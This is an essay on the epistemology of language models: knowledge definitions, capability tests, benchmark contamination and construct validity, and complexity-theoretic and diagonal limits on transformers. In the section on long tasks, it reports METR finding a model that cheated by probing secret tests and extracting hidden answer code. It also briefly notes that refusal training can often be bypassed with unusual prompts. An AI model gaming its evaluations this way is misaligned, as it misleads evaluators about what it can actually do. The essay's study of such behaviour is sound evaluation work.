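An atlas also contains the fact that Berlin is the capital of Germany, but few people would say that the atlas knows it. If knowledge only required a store from which someone could extract true statements, the atlas would qualify. The definitions based on belief exclude it because it has no confidence in one answer over another and cannot respond to a question. A language model can respond to questions, including ones about a queue that nobody has described before.

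Goddu and colleagues don't think this difference matters. They compare language models to maps and abacuses, and hold that the knowledge belongs to the people who make and use these tools. But people also train and use guide dogs, and a guide dog may well know the way home. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog, unlike the map, has needs and places to go of its own. That seems right, but then knowledge depends on whether something acts for itself, not on whether somebody uses it. No set of answers from a model could show them that it acts for itself, because they think its designers gave it the appearance of agency.

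### The right capital in one wording only

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Germany is __" with "Berlin" but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with "Hamburg". Fierro and colleagues use this example to question the gap-filling test, which counts the model as knowing the capital because it succeeds with one wording. Under the belief+ definition, the model does not know the capital if it has high confidence in both answers, since Germany has only one capital. Under the prediction definition, whether it knows depends on how many relevant questions it gets right.

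This problem is common. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models equivalent versions of factual and mathematical questions from four benchmarks. Overall accuracy usually changed only modestly between wordings, but individual answers often switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in the worst cases. The models often answered at least one version correctly, which Faghih and colleagues take to suggest that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it inconsistently. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) draws a similar but more cautious conclusion, that such a model may possess the fact. It adds that determining directly whether a model knows something is inherently difficult.

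One right answer across several wordings of a question is weak evidence by itself that a model knows the answer. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guessed at random each time would get at least one of five wordings right with probability 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76%. A lucky guess is much less likely on an open question, but some open questions have few plausible answers. If the answer is a city in a given country, for example, only a few cities are likely guesses. Inferring knowledge therefore requires comparing the model's results with how often guessing would succeed.

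The philosopher Colin Radford imagined a similar case in a person. Albert, an examinee, gives 1603 as the year of Queen Elizabeth's death but believes he is only guessing. He also gets most of the other questions right, so he seems to have learned this history and not forgotten it. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Others reply that he has an unspoken belief, or that he doesn't know. A model with unstable answers is harder to classify, because Albert gives only one answer. If he said 1603 to one examiner and 1588 to the next, it would be hard to say which date he believed.

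That difficulty affects every definition that includes belief. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) reports Herrmann and Levinstein's proposal that attributing a belief should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use rather than a single verbal report. A model that switches between Berlin and Hamburg does badly on coherence. A tester could check use by asking it to plan a visit to the German parliament and seeing which city it picks. If the results remain mixed, "it gives the right answer in most wordings" may describe the model better than either "it believes this" or "it does not".

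"Know" may also have a sense in which none of this matters. If a teacher asks how many pupils know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the answer seems to be the number who write "Vienna". Some epistemologists accept this as a lightweight kind of knowledge that requires only true belief, though most of them think there is also a stronger kind.

### Right by accident

In 1963 Edmund Gettier published two cases in which someone has a justified true belief that doesn't seem to be knowledge. In a later example of the same type, James looks across a park and sees a perfect robot dog, which he takes to be real. A real dog is hidden nearby, so his belief that there is a dog in the park is true. He has good reason for the belief, but he is right only by luck.

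A model that picks the correct answer, "Berlin", because it is the longest option is right by luck, like someone who wins a bet on a coin toss. This is not quite a Gettier case, because the model lacks the good grounds that James had. A tester can expose the model's reliance on length by changing the lengths of the options.

A real Gettier case for a model could involve Kazakhstan, which renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. Suppose a model was trained only on text written before 2019. If asked for the capital's name today, it would answer "Astana". That answer is true, and good sources supported it when they were written. But the training text covers neither change, and the same answer would have been wrong in 2020. A tester can discover this gap by asking what the city was called in 2020.

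Cases like these suggest testing what a system would have said in other circumstances, which is the subject of Nozick's sensitivity condition. This is easy when the fact is in a document in a language model's prompt, because a tester can change the document and see whether the answer changes. If the model learned the fact in training, the tester would have to train another model on altered text or settle for a less exact test. Most epistemologists now reject sensitivity as a requirement for knowledge, partly because it implies that a man can know he has hands without knowing that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon. Many prefer safety, which requires roughly that the belief could not easily have been false. Safety can be tested in much the same way, although someone has to decide which circumstances are close enough to count.

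A belief can be true by luck because of the believer's surroundings. In one example, Henry drives through a county full of barn fronts that look exactly like barns and happens to look at the only real one. A model with a search tool could be in his position if it opened the one accurate page among many convincing fakes. Its answer and internal activity could be the same as if the other pages were accurate too, so someone would have to check those pages to notice the luck. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of luck rules out knowledge, and Sosa accepts that Henry knows he is looking at a barn.

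*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) applies Gettier's idea more widely. It describes models that take the right actions but explain them wrongly, and calls this a form of epistemic luck. The inference seems too quick. A cyclist may be wrong about how she keeps her balance, but she doesn't stay upright by luck. A wrong explanation shows that the model cannot report what led to its success. Evaluators can test separately whether the success was accidental, by changing the situation and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

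### Understanding and consciousness

Someone may know that something is true without understanding why. Goddu and colleagues imagine coloured lights appearing on a wall in a repeating sequence of green, yellow and red. After a while an observer can predict green after red without realising that there is a traffic light outside or knowing what would change the sequence. This is a good example of prediction without understanding, but it supports their title less well, because the observer does seem to know that green comes next.

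Behaviour can also provide evidence of understanding, but testers have to ask different questions. A tester could ask what would appear on the wall if someone closed the curtains. Goddu and colleagues would not accept a right answer as proof, because they think no amount of prediction can give a model the notion of making something happen.

None of the five definitions mentions consciousness, and a person in dreamless sleep still knows the capital of Germany. Some theories of justification bring it in by holding that a belief can be justified only by what the subject can find by introspecting on its own experience. On such a theory, a model without experience could have no justified beliefs, however well it answered. Fred Dretske wanted an account on which frogs and rats can know things, and he thought reliable information was enough for knowledge. His account leaves open whether a knower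 has to be conscious.

### Disputes that more tests would not settle

Behavioural tests can in principle show whether a model meets a definition of knowledge that refers only to truth, confidence, consistency and what the model would say if things were different. In practice the tests will be incomplete, though more testing helps. Tests alone cannot show whether an answer rests on the reasons the model gives, whether it comes from a love of truth, or whether the model is an agent with a stake in anything. Researchers could investigate the first question by studying what causes the answer inside the model, but it is less clear what they would look for in the other two cases.

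Suppose two people agree on every answer a model has given, or would give, about Germany. One says the model knows the capital because it is right in 19 wordings out of 20. The other says it doesn't because knowledge requires caring about the truth. They disagree about what knowledge requires, even if they describe it as a disagreement about the evidence, so asking another thousand questions would not help. More questions might help if they disagreed about whether the model was guessing. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes over whether models have human-like capacities or only match patterns to deep disagreements about language and cognition. Fierro and colleagues similarly think their respondents differed about models partly because they preferred slightly different definitions.

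*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) grants that a model's outputs are often indistinguishable from human judgements, but argues that the process behind them is not a form of judgement. Better outputs would not refute this argument, because it already allows for them. The argument depends on what the process is and on what one requires of a judgement.

The choice of definition can still matter. Edward Craig argued that people have the concept of knowledge because they need to identify reliable informants. Someone deciding whether to trust a model's answers about capitals has that need. That person can decide without judging the model's motives, but needs to check more than one wording of the questions.

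## What it is for a model to be able to do something, and when a passed test shows it

Filling in "Berlin" is getting a fact right, whereas adding numbers, translating a letter and putting a queue in order are tasks. To test whether a model can do such tasks, we need an account of ability. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to succeed under ideal conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are ideal. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model can do something if, roughly, it would reliably succeed when it tried. Philosophers have debated similar accounts of human ability since the early twentieth century. Most of the difficulty is in explaining what "reliably" and "tried" mean for a language model.

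Harding and Sharadin's main example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. To find out, a tester has to decide which vases to show him and what counts as a right answer. If the task is adding two-digit numbers, a test item could be the pair 23 and 34, and a model succeeds on it by outputting 57. The tester also has to set the background conditions, such as the lighting and whether Kevin may pick up the vase. For a language model, these include the wording of the question, the method of picking each token from the probabilities, and any tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with its architecture and weights, so everything else counts as background.

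### From one right answer to reliable success

Harding and Sharadin start with a deliberately naive protocol. The tester picks one item and one set of background conditions, runs the model, and concludes that it has the ability if the output is right and lacks it if the output is wrong.

One right answer doesn't show that a model can do something, because it could be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If "57" is one of its 100,000 possible tokens, it will start its answer to 23 + 34 correctly about once in 100,000 tries. Given long enough, it would also write a sound legal opinion. Nobody would say that it can do arithmetic or law, so a test needs to show success on a range of items. The success rate required depends on the ability. Succeeding one time in ten is too rare to count as being able to add in any useful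 sense, but it may be a serious problem if the task is writing a convincing phishing email.

One wrong answer is also too little to show inability, because an auxiliary factor, such as a dark room for Kevin or a badly chosen prompt for a model, may have caused it. This suggests what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of background conditions. They think most machine-learning researchers have this analysis in mind.

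### A prompt that gives away the answer

The orthodox analysis is too permissive. Suppose the prompt tells the model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly outputs 57. A tester could write a program that works out each sum and puts the answer in the prompt. The model would then succeed on every item under one set of background conditions, so on the orthodox analysis it could add, although it only has to copy. Harding and Sharadin also consider a prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 before posing the same sum. If the model outputs 57, it has again given the right answer without adding.

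Kevin could do well in similar ways. He might have seen these vases before and remember their labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, in a collection where the battered ones happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he would get a high score but might be unable to spot forgeries in another shop.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. They say that a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, but they do not claim that the model has intentions. On their conditional analysis, a model can do a task if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the test items when it tries.

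To find out whether an output is directed at the task, they suggest changing the input. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task, and stay the same when the tester alters something irrelevant. If a model is really adding, replacing 23 with 24 should turn 57 into 58, and asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should still produce 57. A model instructed to output 57 fails the first part, because it also gives 57 for 24 + 34. A model instructed to pick a random number fails the second, because its answer will probably change even if the tester only replaces the plus sign with the word "plus". The tester can also check directly whether the model is repeating the number in its instructions, by changing that number to 61 and seeing whether the model outputs 61.

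The relevant changes in this test must be ones that alter the right answer. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes both numbers, but the right answer is still 57. A model that multiplied any two numbers it received would also pass both parts of the test. It would answer 782 to the original question and 816 after the change from 23 to 24, and rewording the question would not change its answer. A tester who relied on this test alone would conclude that the model was trying to add and failing. The full definition avoids this mistake, because multiplication explains 782 better than addition does, but only if the tester thinks of multiplication.

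The distinction between trying and succeeding helps describe what developers do to models. Harding and Sharadin suggest that putting a few solved examples in the prompt helps get a model to try the right task, while having it reason step by step raises its chance of success once it tries. A model trained to refuse requests for hate speech tries to write it less often, but they think the model usually keeps the ability, since users can often get around the training with an unusual prompt.

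They admit that the case is awkward if the training works so well that no prompt ever makes the model try to write hate speech. Most people would say that such a model can no longer write it, but it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. One possible repair is to say that a model can do something only if it has a real chance of trying something that would succeed.

### What the test leaves open

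Some pairs of abilities always produce the same outputs, so no change to the input can separate them. Harding and Sharadin think that genuine understanding of language and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. They accept that their behavioural test cannot distinguish such pairs, and suggest looking at the computations inside the model. How much this matters depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who only wants correct sums, for example, need not know whether a model adds by carrying digits or by counting up from the larger number.

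The test is also hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, almost any change to the original sentence changes what a good translation would be, so the tester can make few changes that should leave the output the same.

Harding and Sharadin build an evaluation protocol on their analysis. The tester runs the model on many items under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that do not count as attempts, and checks how often the rest are right. Suppose a tester sets 1,000 sums, discards 990 outputs and finds the other ten correct. The success rate is 100%, but ten sums are poor evidence that the model can add. A tester who wanted a good result could also dismiss the failures as non-attempts. Harding and Sharadin ask testers to decide in advance what counts as an attempt, and to be wary when the attempts cover only a narrow range of items.

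The last step of the protocol has a more basic problem. If the model does not succeed reliably under any of the conditions tried, the tester is supposed to conclude that it cannot do the task. But by the definition, the model can do the task if it succeeds reliably under at least one suitable set of conditions, and the tester has tried only several. To say that the model cannot add, the tester also needs some reason to think that these were close to the best available.

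### Shortcuts and memorised answers

A language model may pass a test by following simple rules that fail on other items. Harding and Sharadin describe work from 2019 by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model from Google that did well on standard tests of inference. Each item asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. McCoy and colleagues found that three simple rules could largely explain BERT's scores. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. This rule would wrongly accept "the cat chased the dog" as following from "the dog chased the cat", because the two sentences share all their words. When they wrote new items on which the rules gave wrong answers, BERT did worse.

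In 2023 Kıcıman and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could reason about causes. One test used the Tübingen dataset, a public collection of paired quantities, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to say which causes the other. They found that GPT-4 had largely memorised the dataset, so its score was poor evidence that it could work out causes, although the memorisation did not show that it couldn't.

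The problem also occurs in newer models than these two. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied Olmo 3, a model whose training data can be inspected. They looked for "semantic duplicates", training examples that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model how to solve it. For example, one test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a different program that does the same job. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, and for about 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder benchmark. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because they checked only the closest matches to each problem and searched only 1% of the data from the first stage of training. Olmo's developers had tried to remove test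 items from the data, but none of the standard methods that Spiesberger and colleagues tried caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then measured how much the duplicates help. They split MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, into two halves and trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of one half. Its accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, while its accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at 28% to 30%. In another experiment, they mixed duplicates into ordinary training data at the rate they estimated for real data, about four duplicates of each test item per 10,000 examples. This raised three models' scores on the unseen half of MuSR by 10 to 11 percentage points.

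Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains mostly do not carry over to similar benchmarks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the gains themselves. Olmo 3 scored close to chance (about 24%) on the detective puzzles throughout, so they were a poor test of whether the gains carried over. The gains did carry over in programming, where training on duplicates of MBPP items raised accuracy on a different benchmark from 55.3% to 67.0%.

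The MuSR result creates a difficulty for testers who follow Harding and Sharadin, who say that a model which gets an item right through contamination will not get an unseen item right. That is reasonable if the model has memorised answers word for word, but Olmo 3 did much better on items it had not seen. By their standard it may well have gained the ability to solve MuSR-type problems, though it would be a mistake to report this as an improvement in reasoning generally.

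Some developers may not mind if a model generalises badly beyond its training data, because it may still be useful if they can include every common kind of task in that data. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that such a model may be useful, and describe benchmark gains as partly shallow but not illusory. Kevin could work for an auctioneer who only ever showed him vases he had seen before. But the auctioneer would need to know that Kevin's success with those vases may not carry over to new ones.

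### Which ability a score measures

A MuSR score is evidence about reasoning only to the extent that the test has construct validity. Psychologists developed this idea for things they cannot observe directly, such as personality. A test should cover all the important aspects of an ability and resemble the situations in which people will rely on that ability. Its results should agree with those of other tests of the same ability, and should not simply follow the results of tests of something else.

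*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on the exam and still do badly on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers, so the score measures less of mathematics than it seems to.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Most (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed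 only moderately well, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Even if the percentages are off by a large margin, a reader can't assume that a benchmark measures reasoning because it has "reasoning" in its name.

One way to check what a test measures is to compare it with other tests meant to measure the same thing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) does this for coreference resolution, the ability to tell, for example, that "he" means Robert in "Robert woke up at 9 a.m. before he went to school." The standard benchmarks define coreference differently and rank models in different orders, so at least one of them is measuring something besides the shared ability. Porada also found that language models beat older systems on the standard tests but often failed when he changed the context slightly.

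### Cheating on long tasks

Success can also mislead when the model has found a way around the task. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported on its attempt to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, a horizon of 11 hours does not mean that the model runs for 11 hours. METR's suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

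METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

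The time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts. If they count as failures, as they do under METR's usual rule, the horizon is 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards them, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If they count as successes, it is over 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

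Each way of scoring measures something different. Counting the cheating as success measures whether the model can get past METR's marking, which is a real and perhaps worrying ability, but not the ability to write the software. Counting it as failure correctly measures how often the model did the work as asked. Using that result to measure what the model can do assumes that it would have failed an honest attempt, and nobody knows whether it would have.

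Harding and Sharadin's analysis favours discarding the attempts in which the model cheated, because the best explanation of those outputs is that they were directed at the score. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate gives very little information. METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so it may be better to look for conditions under which the model makes honest attempts.

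In the meantime, METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on further benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This evidence led it to believe that the model was not far beyond its rivals at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Even without cheating, a horizon measured on these tasks may not carry over to other work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of ways in which its tasks differ from real ones. A program can score all of them, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Witkin concludes that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a good deal of paid work is writing software, but these differences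 are a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of work in general. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI to argue that the tasks models can manage in real research are much shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart suggest.

METR has since widened its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes longer tasks and tasks that require judgement. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model's record on tasks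 that a program can mark is therefore not a safe guide to how it will do on tasks that need an expert's opinion.

### The case that robust success is enough

Suppose a model gives the right sum for any two numbers, including long ones that nobody has written down before. Suppose also that it does this however the question is worded, and that its answers change when they should. There is a strong case that the model can add, and that no further fact about it could change that.

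In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) want a way to compare systems as different as drone swarms and medical image classifiers, and they understand abilities as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", or tendencies to succeed in many different circumstances. On this view, two systems can share an ability even if they work in quite different ways.

It is also hard to see why success should be discounted if it comes from a shortcut that never fails. BERT's word-matching counted against it because the rule gave wrong answers on some items. Harding and Sharadin agree that if Kevin had a trick that worked on every vase, or had memorised every Ming vase there is, it would be fair to say that he can detect forgeries.

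People also judge one another this way. They decide whether a child can add by her answers, without looking inside her head. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing took a similar approach to thinking, proposing to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. One objection was that a machine might produce the right words without any thoughts or feelings. Turing replied that nobody can check for these in other people either.

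The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known counterexample in 1981. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) describes it as a machine that consists only of an enormous table listing a suitable reply to every possible input. The machine could converse as well as an intelligent person, but it only looks up replies. Block concluded that behaving exactly like an intelligent being is not enough to make something intelligent.

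Nobody could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table of all the sums of two two-digit numbers needs only 8,100 entries, but it would fail at three digits, so a tester could easily catch it. A real system that succeeds on a wide range of new inputs must therefore use a method that needs less storage than looking up whole answers. Block's argument shows that the right behaviour does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it gives much less reason to doubt that a particular model can add after it has got thousands of new sums right.

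### Objections from 2026

Konigsberg thinks that AI researchers have followed Turing too closely. They give a model a benchmark, see correct outputs, and conclude that it reasons or understands. He argues that whether a system reasons or understands depends on how it produces its outputs, which better benchmarks of the same type would not reveal. He compares this to psychology in the first half of the twentieth century, when many psychologists refused to study anything except observable behaviour and so could not explain much of what interested them.

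He also replies to Turing's point about other people. When someone says they are in pain, we have more evidence than their words. We know that they have a nervous system like ours, learned as a child what pain is, and share our evolutionary history. None of this supports the conclusion that a machine is in pain when it says so.

This seems right about pain, but it matters less for addition, since we do not need to know someone's evolutionary history to trust their sums. Still, even with simple tests, what a result shows depends on what we already know about the test-taker. Twenty right answers in a history exam are good evidence about a student, because examiners know roughly how much students can memorise. A language model can memorise far more, so the same twenty answers from it are weaker evidence. Testers can respond by giving models more varied and less familiar questions than they would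 give a student.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from human-level results that a system works as people do. The paper applies this objection to Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers trained further on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its creators see it as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that its training rewarded agreement with human choices, so the agreement is unsurprising.

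They also tested whether the agreement is special to Centaur. They let other language models look up a description of a standard experiment on learning from rewards, without training them on the task. These models fitted the human data about as well as Centaur, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. Models without the extra training could also closely match patterns of human brain activity. This is good evidence against treating Centaur's success as a sign that it shares people's mental processes. It is not evidence against the claim that Centaur can predict people's choices, which Da Pelo and colleagues do not deny.

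Both objections concern claims that go beyond ability, and Konigsberg underrates what behaviour can show about those claims. McCoy and colleagues used only BERT's outputs, yet learned something about how it reached them by finding sentences on which following the logic and matching words led to different answers. A researcher can rely on robust success to claim that GPT-5 can put long queues in order, but to claim that it does so by reasoning, they must also rule out shortcuts, either by finding queues on which a shortcut would give the wrong order or by studying what happens inside the model.

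## Limits proved by mathematics

A model that fails with every prompt a tester tries might still succeed with another, but a proof can cover all prompts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using trigram models, an older type of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Suppose such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", where the right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". The model receives only the words "out of" in both cases, so it has to treat the sentences alike. If the two sentences come up equally often, it will be wrong at least half the time, whatever its training data.

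We can prove that a trigram model cannot use anything earlier than the previous two words, without running the model. But the proof covers only systems that see two words, and today's language models see many thousands. More famous impossibility results also show that systems of a certain class cannot do a certain task. Someone then has to find out whether a given product belongs to that class.

### What a transformer can work out in one pass

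Computer scientists often measure the power of transformers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in bits (ones and zeros) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other's outputs can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps have to happen one after another.

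TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits with majority gates can solve when their depth is the same for every input length and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as its square or cube. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer which answers in a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs translate the network into a circuit. Each layer mostly takes weighted averages and does some simple arithmetic, and a small circuit of fixed depth can do the same, using majority gates for the averages. Since the number of layers is fixed, joining these small circuits gives a circuit that gets wider as the input gets longer but keeps the same depth.

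The translation assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, using a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A transformer with unlimited precision, which nobody could build, could do more.

The usual example of a problem that TC⁰ circuits seem unable to solve is connectivity in a directed graph. Given a list of one-way streets, the task is to decide whether someone can drive from the station to the museum. This is one of the hardest problems in a class called NL, which contains the problems that a computer could solve with very little memory if it always guessed right when it had a choice. A driver who always guessed the right turning would need to remember only which junction she was at and how many streets she had taken. If TC⁰ circuits could solve this problem, they could solve every problem in NL. Complexity theorists generally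 believe that they cannot, but nobody has proved it, so this limit depends on a conjecture as well as a proof. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ circuits can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

Working out who is ahead of whom in a queue is also a connectivity problem. Each "in front of" relation is a one-way link, and Ann is ahead of Carl if a chain of links leads from Ann to Carl. But a queue is a single line without branches, and special cases can be easier than the general problem, so the result for directed graphs does not by itself show that queues are too hard.

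### More steps or more layers

A transformer that writes a chain of thought can use the tokens it has already written as a record of its progress. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that how much this helps depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input.

If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length (about 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, and 20 for a million), the gain is slight. The transformer can then solve only problems in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory and no lucky guesses. It still cannot solve directed connectivity unless L and NL are equal. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can imitate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and is always in one of a fixed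 number of states, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. If the number grows with the square of the input's length, the transformer can solve directed connectivity.

With a polynomial number of tokens, meaning one that grows as some fixed power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route between two towns.

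Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, moving one square at a time. The transformer uses its generated text as the tape, writing one token for each step to record what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find out what is on the current square, the transformer adds up the moves so far, looks back for the last time the machine was at that position, and reads the symbol it wrote there. But an ordinary computer can run a transformer for a polynomial number of tokens in polynomial time, so a transformer limited to that many tokens cannot solve anything outside P.

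The imitation requires an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the numbers between layers. More importantly, the proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also think that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes would often take too much computation to be practical.

The limits on a single pass also differ between theory and practice, because they concern inputs of unlimited length. A model that cannot solve a problem at every length may still solve it at every length used in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculate that a transformer with 32 layers can solve connectivity for graphs of up to 128 points, and one with 80 layers for graphs of up to 2.1 billion. The maximum size grows this fast because a network can find long routes by joining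 shorter ones. Each round of joining doubles the distance it can cover, and on these figures two extra layers are enough for each doubling.

Just naming 2.1 billion points would take more than 2 billion tokens, whereas Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of the longest input a real model accepts. The single-pass theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an 80-layer model to fail on any graph that fits into its input. The theorem does not establish whether a trained model has learned the method. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on a different task, recognising patterns in strings, and found that the depth needed for successful training closely matched their theory.

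### The diagonal argument

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, claim to prove that no method of building or training models could eliminate hallucinations. They treat a model as a program that, given any string of text, always finishes and outputs another string. They assume each question has exactly one right answer and count every other output as a hallucination.

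Their proof uses a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose that someone lists all the models of a certain type, lists all possible questions, and records what each model answers. With yes-or-no questions, the table might start like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
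| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Right answer | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers on the diagonal, which are in bold. Model A is therefore wrong about Question 1, Model B about Question 2 and Model C about Question 3. The same method works if the table never ends, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. More training would not help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training.

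If the answers can be any text, the models do even worse. The right answer to Question 10 can then be a string that none of the first ten models gave, and every other question can follow the same pattern. Model A is then wrong about every question, Model B about every question from Question 2 onwards, and every model on the list about infinitely many questions.

This argument requires a program that can list the models it applies to. Xu and colleagues think it covers all current language models, because they all finish in polynomial time and a program can list the models that do. No program can list all the models that always finish, so for the general case they apply the argument to one model at a time, as a list of one.

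The proof does not identify a question that any real model gets wrong. The answers in the bottom row are right only because someone defined them after seeing the models' answers. If Question 1 is whether Berlin is the capital of Germany, and Model A answers yes, the bottom row describes a world in which Berlin is not the capital. Xu and colleagues have shown only that for any list of models there is some possible set of right answers on which all of them err. They say that this result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but the actual facts may not be such a set.

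The argument applies to all programs, not just language models, and even to designs that nobody has thought of yet. It also applies to people if a program could in principle compute what they would say. Even if no program could, we could add a row to the table for a person and reverse one of her answers. So the argument does not support the view that people can know things that machines cannot.

The diagonal argument also does not show that the right answers are beyond all machines. In Xu and colleagues' proof, a program can compute those answers by running each model on its question and changing the model's answer, but that program is not on the list of models. Ord and Kieu make a related point in *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation* about attempts to rule out hypothetical machines more powerful than any computer. They argue that a diagonal argument produces a contradiction only if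 machines of some type can compute their own diagonal, so it does not rule out a different type of machine that computes that diagonal.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version, in which a single set of acceptable answers makes every possible program err on infinitely many questions. They do not think this result matters much in practice. A model that answers every question of up to a million characters correctly and gets all the longer ones wrong makes infinitely many errors, but its users may never see one.

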